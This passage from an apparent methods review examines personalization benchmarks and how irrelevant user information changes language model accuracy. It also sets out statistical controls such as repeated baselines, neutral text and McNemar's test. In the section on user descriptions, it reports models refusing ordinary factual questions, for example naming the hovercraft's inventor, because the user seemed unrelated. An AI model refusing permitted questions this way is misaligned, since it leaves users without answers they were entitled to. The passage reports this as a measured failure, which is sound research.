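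The number of preferences also changes, from one in the relevant condition to five in the irrelevant condition and six in the mixed set. Llama3-70B may have followed the relevant preference less often in the mixed set because the other five were irrelevant, because there were so many, or because the relevant one was third in the list. Testers could separate these causes by moving the relevant preference to different positions and replacing the other five with neutral sentences of the same length. They could also add a condition with a single irrelevant preference to compare with the single relevant one.

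More preferences don't always cause a fall like the one in the mixed set. In PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for Claude 3 Sonnet, though under quite different conditions.

The two preferences about classes contradict each other. A test could reasonably include such a pair, since real users sometimes contradict themselves, but this pair is present whenever there are irrelevant preferences, so nobody can tell whether the models were distracted by irrelevance or by the contradiction. Three of the five preferences also concern learning, and someone who asks exam questions may well be a student. A model could plausibly take "I perform better with scheduled, interactive classes" as a reason to make its explanation more interactive. With only five sentences in use, one poorly chosen item can affect every result in two of the three conditions.

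PERG also can't measure over-personalization, because a correct reply can pass even if it includes a needless remark about vegan skincare. The benchmark measures how often irrelevant preferences cause wrong answers or keep models from following relevant ones. It doesn't measure how often models use irrelevant preferences, so it can't measure a model's selectivity either.

The judge may also count some good replies as failures. It is instructed to rate how well the model adjusted its reply, using the baseline reply for comparison. If the baseline was already short and simple, a model that left it alone would satisfy a user who likes short, simple answers, but the judge might give it a low rating for not adjusting. This could partly explain why Okite and colleagues report that preferences for clarity caused many alignment failures on MMLU. They attribute the failures to models ignoring a preference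 when they are trying to get the answer right.

A model's chosen option is harder to identify when the prompt contains a preference. The paper reports this comparison for 12 models. With a preference in the prompt, 10 of them failed more often to state an option in the requested form, and for 8 of them the number of such replies rose by more than 40%. Okite and colleagues don't penalize these replies, but they have to interpret more of them than at baseline. If they sometimes misinterpret a reply, some correct answers will appear to have broken. The first step's 99.5% accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the researchers measured it on data from an earlier project, not on replies to prompts containing preferences.

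*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of made-up or unsupported model output, reports that some of TruthfulQA's answers are inaccurate, partly because the facts have since changed. If a preference makes a model replace an outdated answer with a true one, PERG counts the change as a breakage. The effect on PERG's totals should be small, since TruthfulQA supplies only 11% of the questions.

### A result that doesn't add up

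For Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA with irrelevant preferences, the paper reports a breakage rate of 35.8% and a performance variation of 76.1%. Together, these figures limit how accurate the model can have been at baseline. Let *a* be its baseline accuracy. The share of all questions that it answered correctly both times is *a*(1 − *b*), and the share that it answered correctly at least once is *a*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *v*). The second share can't be more than 1, so:

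*a* ≤ (1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*) = 0.239/0.642 ≈ 0.37

Baseline accuracy was therefore at most about 37%, and it could be that high only if the irrelevant preferences led the model to correct all its mistakes. This conflicts with other results in the paper. With relevant preferences, the same model had a breakage rate of 18.1% and a variation of 28.2% on these questions, so from a baseline of 37% or less, it would have answered at most 36% correctly. But the chart of its accuracy with relevant preferences has a scale that starts at 40%.

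Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Janus-7B show the same pattern, with variations of 74% to 80% on CommonsenseQA, while Llama3-70B has a variation of 11.5%. One possible explanation is that the runs with irrelevant preferences covered only part of the exam for these four models, and that the missing questions counted toward the variation but not the breakage rate.

The totals for Mistral-7B fit this explanation. In the mixed condition, its robustness error was 44.5% on TruthfulQA, 43.9% on MMLU and 69.9% on CommonsenseQA, but only 45.5% overall. An average that low means CommonsenseQA supplied only 4% to 6% of the questions in the calculation, although it makes up 17% of the benchmark. So the overall breakage rates of these four models in the mixed and irrelevant conditions seem to depend mostly on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Their separate CommonsenseQA results are best set aside until someone reruns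 them.

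## How can a tester tell an effect of the preference from chance?

A language model can answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Adding text can also change a borderline answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right, whatever the text says. If the added text is "I am vegan", the breakage rate includes every new error, whether or not the preference caused it. Corrected answers don't offset these errors, so the rate is above zero for almost any model, even if the preference does no harm.

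### Breakage when the preference has no effect

Let *p* be the chance that a model answers a particular question correctly on a single run. If the preference has no effect, this chance is the same with and without it. The model then gets the question right at baseline and wrong with the preference with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging this over all questions and dividing by the average share of correct answers at baseline gives:

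expected breakage with no effect = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[*p*]

Suppose a model takes a test with 1,000 questions. It always answers 600 of them correctly, has a 70% chance of answering each of another 300 correctly, and has a 10% chance on each of the last 100. The table shows what happens on average if it answers them all twice.

| Chance of a correct answer | Questions | Right at baseline | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
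|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 820 | 72 | 72 |

Baseline accuracy is 82%. On average, 72 of the 820 correct answers become wrong, an expected breakage rate of 8.8%. An average of 72 wrong answers also become correct, so average accuracy stays the same.

Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much breakage to expect by chance. If a model had an 82% chance of answering each question correctly, the expected breakage rate would be 18%. If it always got the same 820 questions right and the other 180 wrong, the rate would be zero. A tester therefore has to measure how much the model's answers vary from run to run.

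A model's answers can vary a lot between runs of the same prompt. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical assistant the same sixteen invented patients ten times and recorded yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. The decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs, and this figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. These figures count changes in both directions. If a model says yes with probability *p*, two runs differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If answers were instead scored as right or wrong, only half of such changes would be from right to wrong. For the first model, 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision came out the same way all ten times. As in the table, most of the variation came from a minority of close cases.

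A tester who keeps only the questions that a model got right at baseline also keeps some lucky answers. In the table, the model gets 10 of the hardest questions right at baseline, then gets 9 of them wrong on the next run. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar change when they started from answers that a model rarely gave. They placed one of these answers in the conversation, added a remark from the user and asked again. Most models went back to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said. Someone who looked only at the number of changed answers might have concluded that the models were deferring to the user.

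### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model the 1,000 questions once without a preference and once with an irrelevant one. Without the preference, the model answers 820 correctly. With it, the model gets 72 of those wrong but corrects 60 of its 180 earlier mistakes. The table shows the measures for this result and for a second one, in which the model corrects only 30 mistakes.

| Measure | 60 repaired | 30 repaired |
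|---|---|---|
| Breakage rate | 72/820 = 8.8% | 72/820 = 8.8% |
| Performance variation | 1 − 748/880 = 15% | 1 − 748/850 = 12% |
| Accuracy with the preference | 80.8% | 77.8% |
| Net loss | 1.2 points | 4.2 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 12²/132 = 1.1 | 42²/102 = 17.3 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | About 30% | Below 0.01% |

Because the preference is irrelevant, PERG's robustness error equals the breakage rate, and alignment failure doesn't apply. The breakage rate is 8.8% in both cases, although the model loses far more accuracy in the second. Performance variation is even lower in the second case, because the model changes fewer answers overall.

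McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two conditions on the same questions. It uses only the questions whose result changed, which in the first case are the 72 losses and 60 repairs. If the preference has no effect, each change is equally likely to be a loss or a repair, like the toss of a coin. Getting 72 heads in 132 tosses is unremarkable, but getting 72 heads in 102 tosses would be extraordinary. With *b* losses and *c* repairs, the statistic is:

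χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and testers usually treat 3.84 as the threshold for a clear effect. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this formula to compare prompts on 164 programming problems, because different prompts' results on the same problems are not independent. If only a few answers change, the tester can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) does this for an example with eight fixes and one break.

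In the first result, the 95% confidence interval for the preference's net effect runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 3.5 points, so the result doesn't show that the preference is harmless. A larger test could still reveal a real effect in that range.

The net loss is informative because chance errors cancel out of it on average. If the probability of a correct answer is *p*₀ at baseline and *p*₁ with the preference, then losses minus repairs have an expected value of:

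*p*₀(1 − *p*₁) − *p*₁(1 − *p*₀) = *p*₀ − *p*₁

The share of answers that change is much less sensitive to an effect than the net loss is. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that an effect raises this share above the average chance level of the two conditions by only (*p*₀ − *p*₁)². If a preference lowers the chance of a correct answer from 70% (*p*₀) to 60% (*p*₁), the net loss is 10 percentage points, but the share of changed answers is only 1 point higher than chance would produce. A rate of change close to the chance level is therefore weak evidence that a preference has no effect.

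McNemar's test can miss the effect of a preference that helps on some questions and hurts on equally many others, because the gains and losses cancel. To detect such an effect, a tester has to ask each question several times with and without the preference and check whether accuracy consistently rises on some questions and falls on others.

### Repeating the baseline

A tester can measure how many correct answers a model loses by chance by running the baseline again. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, did this for an agent that keeps notes from past tasks, such as household chores in a simulated home. They ran each task three times without memory and counted it as solved if at least two runs succeeded. They then ran the tasks three more times, still without memory, and the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks counted as solved.

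With notes, the agent failed only 6.5% of the tasks, and 4.5% when it could also check the notes against records of the original tasks. It failed more often when it tried again without notes. Without that comparison, the 6.5% would have looked like harm from the notes. The researchers also had a language model examine 355 failures, made with various kinds of memory, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three of the first runs. The model linked 184 of them to something in the memory and found no link for the other 171.

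Repeating the baseline can also confirm that an effect is real. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles, each of which it had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. Its average success rate in those runs was 58.5%. After ten rounds of memory rewriting, the rate was 38.5%. The loss was therefore 20 points, rather than the 61.5 points a tester would have calculated by assuming that the model could reliably solve all 33 puzzles without memory.

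The tester can also use repeated runs to estimate *p*(1 − *p*) for each question. If the model is right in *k* of *R* runs, the estimate is *k*(*R* − *k*) / [*R*(*R* − 1)]. For 7 correct answers in 10 runs, this is 21/90, or about 0.23. To get the expected chance breakage, the tester averages these estimates over the questions and divides by average accuracy. The tester should mix runs with and without the preference in random order, as Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend, because a company may update a model partway through the test.

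Some testers make the model always choose the most probable next word, as in PERG. At this setting, three of the four models Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer never changed a decision. A model they used through a commercial service still differed from itself in 2.3% of comparisons. Such services handle many requests together, which can slightly change the calculations behind each word.

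A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still switch from a correct answer to a wrong one for reasons unrelated to the preference. If two options are almost equally probable, a harmless extra sentence can reverse their order, and the model will then make the same error every time. Repeating the baseline prompt would not reveal this, because the answer would never change. The tester has to vary the text, and treat *p* as the chance of a correct answer across harmless changes to the prompt.

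### Adding neutral text

In a neutral-text control, the model receives text of similar length and form that contains no information about the user. For example, a tester could replace "I am vegan" and four other preferences with five sentences such as "The library has a green door." The tester then compares the results for the preferences with those for the neutral sentences, again using McNemar's test. Comparing each with the baseline separately isn't enough, because one difference can fall just above the threshold for a clear effect and the other just below it.

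Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, show why this control is needed. They gave six small open models questions from seven benchmarks, then showed each model its first answer and asked again. A simple request to double-check made the models abandon 10.3% of their correct answers. Six reminder lines, such as a request to review the question carefully, raised this to 19.7%, although none suggested an answer. The models always chose the most probable option, so random sampling can't explain the difference.

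The reminders also led the models to correct 9.6% of their wrong answers. At these rates, a model loses more right answers than it gains if it got more than about a third of the questions right the first time. Added text can therefore cause a real drop in accuracy even if it contains no information about the user. McNemar's test would detect this drop but couldn't show whether the preference caused it. The figures don't carry over to preference tests, because a reminder to check an answer encourages the model to change it, while a sentence about a library door doesn't.

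Results for longer texts vary. Zhang and colleagues padded prompts to about 790,000 tokens, and accuracy changed by less than 4 points. But in *The Personalization Trap* (2025), putting 20 unrelated conversations before each question substantially lowered two models' scores on a test of emotional understanding. So did 20 unrelated questions with their answers, even with an instruction to ignore them. A tester therefore can't assume that extra text harmless to one model or task will be harmless to another.

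In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined equal-length prompts with repeated runs. They built an assistant's memory from the same records in two orders, so the two memories kept different records. For each question, they measured how often answers based on the two memories disagreed, then subtracted how often repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed. In one version of the test, the result was 53 percentage points.

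One experiment tested whether the content of a missing record mattered. Without the record that supported the correct answer, accuracy was 21%. Restoring it raised accuracy to 88%, but adding a different record while keeping the prompt the same length raised it only to 28%. The improvement therefore came from the record's content. A preference test can use the same design by replacing one preference with a neutral sentence and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

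Another way to rule out length as the explanation is to make the personal text very short. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) added one to three words to some prompts, for example asking for a "simple function" on behalf of a beginner. In comparisons with a second model, this raised GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 16%, while a full description of the beginner raised it to 77%. Length therefore isn't the whole explanation, but this test doesn't show how much of the difference between 16% and 77% is due to length.

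If the prompt tells the model to tailor its answer to the preference, that instruction might itself cause errors. The neutral condition should therefore also contain a similar instruction, such as a request to take the text above into account.

### Making the conditions comparable

A comparison between relevant and irrelevant preferences needs the same number of preferences in each condition, or enough neutral sentences to make up the difference, and PERG has neither. The preferences should also be similar in length. Akpinar and colleagues partly addressed this by instructing the models that wrote their user descriptions to match the length and detail of an existing collection.

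The order of the list should change at random from question to question. Otherwise, a model that is influenced most by the first or last item could seem to favor whichever preference is there. Every condition should use the same set of random orders.

The best way to separate the effect of relevance from that of wording is to use the same preference in both roles. For example, "When I ask for a calculation, I like to see each step" is relevant to the earlier puzzle whose answer is 68 and irrelevant to the definition of natural language processing. "When I ask what a term means, I like an everyday example" is relevant to the definition and irrelevant to the puzzle. The tester can run both preferences with both questions, then compare the two relevant combinations with the two irrelevant ones. Each preference and each question appears once in each group, so an oddly worded preference or a hard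 question can't by itself create the difference.

These preferences are easier than most real ones because they state when they apply. In PairPref, the model has to infer from the user's situation when a preference applies, but the requests have no fixed answers to check against. A test of correctness may therefore have to use preferences that state when they apply.

The number of different preferences limits how far a result generalizes. PairPref's pairs share 45 preferences, so the pairs are not independent. Lu and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling preferences, each with all its pairs. Adding thousands of questions to PERG would make the estimated effect of its five irrelevant preferences more precise, but wouldn't show whether other irrelevant preferences have the same effect.

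### Why the worst of many scores is too low

If a tester tries many irrelevant preferences and reports the lowest accuracy to show how badly a model can do, random noise will usually put that score below the baseline even if none of the preferences has any effect. If twelve scores are independent and have normally distributed errors, the lowest is on average about 1.6 standard deviations below the true accuracy.

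For the imaginary model with 82% accuracy, the standard deviation of a score on the 1,000 questions is √72/1,000, or about 0.85 points. The lowest of twelve scores would average about 80.6%, an apparent loss of 1.4 points. With 100 questions of the same kind, the apparent loss would be about 4.4 points.

The bias is much larger if a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly with all twelve preferences. Even if no preference had any effect, the model would get credit only for the 600 questions it always gets right and about 4 of the 300 where it has a 70% chance (0.7¹² ≈ 0.014). Its score would be about 60%, compared with 82% for a single run.

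A fair test compares the lowest of twelve scores with preferences to the lowest of twelve with neutral text. Alternatively, the tester can find the preference that lowers the score most on half of the questions, then measure its effect on the other half. *SCORE* (2025) reports the range of accuracy over ten wordings of a prompt and, separately, results for one wording repeated with five random seeds. The repeated runs give some idea of how much chance contributes, but the range of ten noisy scores is wider on average than the range of five (3.1 standard deviations compared with 2.3).

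A different preference may also come out worst when someone repeats the test. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) argues that prompt rankings in general can change this way because the differences between prompts are often small compared with the noise.

Running many significance tests can also produce apparent effects by chance. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used 720 McNemar tests to compare models' exam results under different personas, such as a man and a woman. At a 5% threshold, chance alone could produce up to about 36 significant differences. The researchers found five, and only two remained after they corrected for the number of tests.

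### What a report should state

A tester who publishes the following makes it possible for others to check the result:

- The full text of each prompt, including where the preference appears. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) warns that moving the same instruction to a different turn of the conversation can change the result.
- The exact model version, the dates of the runs, the sampling settings and the number of runs per question.
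- How many answers were right both times, lost, repaired and wrong both times. Readers can calculate breakage, performance variation, net loss and McNemar's statistic from these four counts.
- The same four counts for a repeated baseline and for neutral text.
- A confidence interval for the net loss, and whether it allows for questions that share a preference.
- Every preference tested, how the tester chose it, and its score, including those that had no effect.
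- How many replies in each condition had no readable answer, and how the tester scored them.

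## How much accuracy do models lose when told irrelevant things about the user?

In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that adding an irrelevant sentence to an arithmetic problem could make a language model answer wrongly. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) cites their work as evidence that such text can substantially reduce accuracy. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 instead added information about a person or past conversations. When this information is plainly unrelated to the question, newer models usually lose a few percentage points of accuracy at most. Some older models lose far more, and so do recent ones when the information seems relevant but isn't.

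### Names and favorite colors

In August 2025, Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported testing nine open models on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks, including law, physics and geometry. The models had between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each prompt began with a sentence that gave the model one of 12 names or one of six favorite colors, and the baseline was the same prompt without that sentence.

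The largest drop in accuracy was almost 30 percentage points. It isn't typical, because it is the most extreme result from 4,374 combinations of model, task and sentence. But a drop this large is probably not due to chance, since even the smallest task has 200 questions.

For each model and task, the researchers also tested whether accuracy with the worst name and the worst color, meaning those with the lowest accuracy, differed significantly from the baseline. The share of tasks with a significant effect ranged from 14% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model with colors to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B with colors. Because these are the worst of several results, chance alone could produce a significant drop in up to about 14% of tasks with six colors (1 − 0.975⁶) and 26% with twelve names. Chance may therefore explain the lowest rates, but it can't explain the 59%.

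In 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, models did significantly better with even the worst name or color than with no sentence. An opening sentence of this kind might have helped on those tasks whatever it said. A baseline with a neutral sentence would have tested this.

The names and colors in the study's prompts described the model, not the user, and a model told that its name is Gustavo may try to answer as it imagines Gustavo would. The study shows that trivial personal details in a prompt can change answers, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose if those details were about the user.

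### Descriptions of the person asking

In October 2025, Akpinar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of factual questions, placing a short self-description of the user before each question. Their two-classifier filter for objective questions removed 19% of PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, but no more than 2% of any other set.

Some user descriptions matched the question, such as one of a trainee in the relevant field. The researchers drew the unmatched ones at random from a large public collection, so a question about a biologist might be paired with a description of an aspiring shipbroker. The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, in percent.

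| Model | No description | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 41.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 55% of baseline accuracy, is for Claude 3 Sonnet, which fell by 22 points on PubMedQA. The other five models lost between 3 and 9 points on PubMedQA, but at most 1.3 points on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 87.6% to 60.0% on TriviaQA. No model changed significantly on GPQA, which has difficult science questions.

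Losses expressed as a share of the baseline can mislead when the baseline is low. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 12.2% to 5.1%. It lost 58% of its baseline, a larger share than on PubMedQA, but only 7 points. Its largest loss in points was 28, on TriviaQA, but that was only 32% of its baseline there.

Many of the lost answers were refusals. The researchers analyzed 2,000 questions that a model answered correctly either with no user description or with an unmatched one, but not both. In 868 cases, the model refused by citing a lack of knowledge, though it had answered the same question without the description. In another 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One model refused to name the inventor of the hovercraft after being told that the user was a professional swimmer from Colombia. Claude 3 Sonnet's 18%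 accuracy on PubMedQA fits this pattern, since random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. Refusals don't help the user, but they are less likely to mislead than confident false answers.

### Do matched descriptions give away the answer?

Matched descriptions significantly raised the accuracy of three models on PubMedQA. This might mean that models answer better when the user seems to belong to the field, but the descriptions could also contain hints, since the tested model wrote them to fit the question.

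One question asks where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine. The matched description mentions a user researching the pioneers of biological rhythm studies, which reveals who Aschoff was. Another description, from a part of the study that varied the user's expertise, mentions German universities, which narrows down the answer. A hint the model wrote can't add knowledge it lacks, but might help it recall something.

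These hints don't seem to have helped much on SimpleQA, where matched descriptions changed each model's accuracy by less than 3 points, and never significantly. They could matter more on PubMedQA, because a description of a doctor who has seen a treatment work would suggest the answer "yes". A tester could check this by using a description written for a different question on the same subject, which would keep the user's field but remove most hints.

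*PersonaDual* reports a similar but much weaker pattern for a model trained to handle user information selectively. The model's accuracy was 0.8 points lower with unmatched descriptions than with no description, and 1.1 points higher with matched ones.

### Small losses of accuracy, many needless remarks

PRISK, which Wang and colleagues released in August 2026, measures the effects of a user profile and memories separately. The profile lists ten attributes, including age, profession, mental health and a stated preference. The memories are past conversations that share a subject with the question but don't help answer it. For example, a question about the causes of the French Revolution comes with a memory that the user once visited Paris and enjoyed the food. Each model answers questions with neither, with the profile alone, with the memories alone, and with both.

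The profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%, and typically by less, across nine results on three existing exams covering arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge. The paper reports accuracy for only three of its 13 models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The effect on needless personal remarks was much greater. The average score for avoiding them fell by about half when models had a profile. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 100 to 12, although its accuracy dropped by no more than 4.3%. In a statistical model that separated the effects of profiles and memories, the profile lowered the judge's rating by about 2 points on a five-point scale, while memories lowered it by only 0.01.

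The two measures differ so much because a reply can include a needless remark and still give the correct answer, as in the earlier reply about GDP and crime statistics. A model can add such a remark to almost any reply, but a profile is likely to change the answer only if the model was close to choosing a different one.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, also found little effect on factual questions. They gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of a user's background and personality. On the exam MMLU-Pro, the descriptions did not systematically make models more likely to give in to the user. They gave in because the user challenged their answers. Giving in is only one way for a model to lose accuracy, but the result fits the small losses in PRISK.

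### Histories that mislead

The losses are much larger when the added material seems to call for a particular answer. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, August 2026) tested conversation histories that lead a model to apply something valid in one case to another where it isn't. In the "task boundary" scenario, the user sets a rule for one task and then moves on to another. For example, the user first requires a strict XML template for a factory's production system, then asks for a quick check outside production, with only the battery voltage as a plain number. One model returned the entire template.

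The table shows results, in percent, for a subset of these cases. The harmless history keeps the task and the relevant conversation but leaves out the trap. The overall score averages correctness with format, relevance and efficiency.

| History given to the model | Overall score | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 |
| Harmless | 94 | 98 |
| Misleading | 31 | 45 |

The harmless history, a control, shows that past conversation alone didn't cause the drop. Length doesn't explain it either, because a quarter of the misleading history still lowered correctness to 52%.

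The measured loss depends on the judge. Correctness fell by 52 points when graded by GPT-5.2, the main judge, but by 30 when graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a case like the battery check, the right number may appear inside the unwanted template, so judges could reasonably disagree about whether the reply is correct. The effect also varied between models. On the full set of task-boundary cases, Gemini 3 Flash's overall score fell from 87% to 47%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 86% to 77%.

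Another scenario shows that a user's tone can lower accuracy. The user says that epinephrine would be fatal for one child with a rare condition, and insults the assistant for having recommended it. The user then asks about a different, healthy child with a severe allergic reaction, for whom epinephrine is the correct treatment. Correctness was 92% with no history, 91% when the history gave the same medical facts without the insults, and 66% when it included the insults.

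These histories contain old instructions and old cases, not facts about the user's tastes. PFQABench, from *When Personalization Misleads* (January 2026), is closer to the setting of a personalized assistant. It combines long chat histories with 500 questions about the user and 500 factual questions whose answers should not depend on the user. It tests for the errors described earlier, in which a model answers to fit the user's history instead of the truth, and defines them the same way as the breakage rate.

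The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using four ways of giving them the user's history. The models got between 8.8% and 40.4% of the factual questions right. The main results don't include scores without the history, so we can't calculate the loss from them. But it seems to have been large, because a repair that removed the history's influence where it detected a risk raised 11 of the 12 scores to between 75% and 86%.

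One experiment in the paper compares results with and without the user's history. Small models simulated users who asked a larger model about facts they didn't know, then answered questions on what they had learned. The small models' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the larger model had the user's history. Human users might notice errors that a small model misses.

### Why the results differ so much

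The table compares the effects on correct answers. The studies used different questions, so the differences between rows are only a rough guide.

| Study | Models | Added material | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues, August 2025 | 9 open models | A name or favorite color for the model | No such sentence | Almost 30 points lower at worst |
| Akpinar and colleagues, October 2025 | 6 models | An unmatched description of the user | No description | 3 to 22 points lower on PubMedQA, no significant change on GPQA |
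| *When Personalization Misleads*, January 2026 | 3 small open models | The user's chat history | No history, but only in the simulation | 9% to 40% correct with the history; 10.5% lower in the simulation |
| PRISK, August 2026 | 3 recent models | A user profile | No profile | Up to 4.3% lower |
| MemTrapBench, August 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | A misleading history | No history, and a harmless one | 30 or 52 points lower than with no history, depending on the judge |

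Part of the spread comes from the age of the models. Claude 3 Sonnet lost 28 points on TriviaQA when given unmatched descriptions, but its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost only half a point on the same questions. Newer models have replaced both, so the 55% figure is not a reliable estimate for current assistants.

The content of the added description also affects a single model's accuracy. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31.5% with no description and 31.4% with an unmatched one. It scored 14.5% when the user was described as believing what they read without checking, and 16.0% when the user was described as a skeptic who demands evidence. Neither trait changes the correct answer, but both concern how the user treats facts, and a model might respond to them by lecturing, hedging or declining to answer. A test with only plainly unrelated descriptions would have made this model look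 almost perfectly robust.

A third factor is the instruction in the prompt. PERG instructs the model to tailor its answers, whereas Akpinar and colleagues told the model in their main tests that it was an objective question-answering assistant. Claude 3 Sonnet lost 58% of its baseline accuracy on SimpleQA with that instruction and 89% without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy changed by 0.3% with the instruction and 22% without it. The headline loss of 55% comes from a test that included this safeguard.

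The earlier *PrefDisco* results showed that asking a model to personalize can also lower accuracy when the preferences are relevant. Accuracy fell further, to 60.1%, when models had to ask about the preferences. So some of the loss in tests with irrelevant preferences may come from the request to personalize.

Irrelevant text that isn't about the user can also lower accuracy. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that documents without the answer lowered a model's scores by 30% to 40% of their original value. The model had not yet been trained as an assistant, so the figure may not apply to finished products. Of the five studies, only MemTrapBench controls for the effect of adding harmless text, so extra text alone may explain some of the losses in the others.

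### Are larger models more robust?

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more robust. In PERG, larger models mostly kept more of their correct answers, except in the Qwen3 family. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared three sizes in each of three families and found no significant effect of size on robustness to names and colors. However, they tested only nine models and used a measure based on the worst result, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

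In Akpinar and colleagues' tests, which generation a model belonged to seems to have mattered more than its size. They estimate that Claude 3 Sonnet has about 70 billion parameters and the newer Claude 3.5 Haiku about 20 billion, yet Haiku lost far less accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they estimate at 175 billion, lost the same number of points on PubMedQA as Haiku. Anthropic does not publish these sizes, so the comparison is uncertain.

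The larger model wasn't consistently more accurate on PFQABench either. Qwen2.5-14B answered more factual questions correctly than Qwen2.5-7B with two of the four ways of passing on the history, and fewer with the other two.

PRISK scores models of several sizes from five families on how well they avoid needless remarks. The table shows each model's score when it had a user profile, where 100 is best.

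| Family | Scores, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B: 46.8; 8B: 55.5; 14B: 53.0; 32B: 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 40.1; 70B: 45.5 |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5: 12.0; Sonnet 4.6: 26.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | mini: 97.3; full model: 86.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash Lite: 47.6; Flash: 79.8; Pro: 10.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger open models are better at avoiding needless remarks. They call Qwen3's improvement steady, although the 14B model scored slightly below the 8B. The largest GPT and Gemini models did worse than the smaller ones, by a very large margin in Gemini's case. The researchers suggest that small open models may leave the profile out because they fail to connect it with the question. That could explain why all of the open models beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not why the larger Qwen3 models did better than the smallest one.

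Some of the conflict may come from treating two abilities as one. To keep a correct answer, a model must stay focused on the question, and larger models may be better at this. Leaving out an irrelevant detail requires the model to judge what belongs in a reply, which depends heavily on how its developer trained it to treat users. This would also fit the weak support for Feng and colleagues' claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 86.3, though both are large commercial models.

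## Why do models use preferences that do not apply?

Suppose an assistant's memory records that a user is vegan, and the assistant adds plant-based recipes to a definition of natural language processing. This could have at least four causes. The memory system may have passed on a preference it should have held back. The model may have been unable to recognize that the preference didn't apply. It may have been able to, but decided to use the preference anyway. Or it may have decided not to use it, but still brought up recipes while writing. All four produce the same reply, so researchers have to examine the steps before the reply to tell them apart.

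### What the memory system supplies

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, studied how models behave when a memory system chooses which information they see. They wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users, based on long conversations. They then tested six models, both without memory and with four memory systems. The simplest system retrieves the stored passages most similar to the question. The other three (Mem0, MemU and MemOS) first condense the conversations into notes, profiles or linked records.

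Adding memory lowered the models' overall scores by 26% to 61%, and more elaborate memory systems generally caused larger drops. But only 418 of the questions test for needless personal references. The overall score also covers deferring to the user's false or one-sided claims and giving nearly the same reply to different questions.

Of these, 318 are unrelated to anything the system has stored about the user. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. The other 100 are "baiting" questions, which resemble something the system has stored but aren't about it. In one, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover quickly. The user's own sport is related to the question but doesn't apply. The table shows how well two models avoided needless personal references, on a scale where 100 is best.

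| Memory system | GPT-4o mini: fully irrelevant | GPT-4o mini: baiting | Gemini 2.5 Flash: fully irrelevant | Gemini 2.5 Flash: baiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 59.0 | 69.0 | 40.2 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 32.5 | 28.8 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 25.7 | 22.4 |
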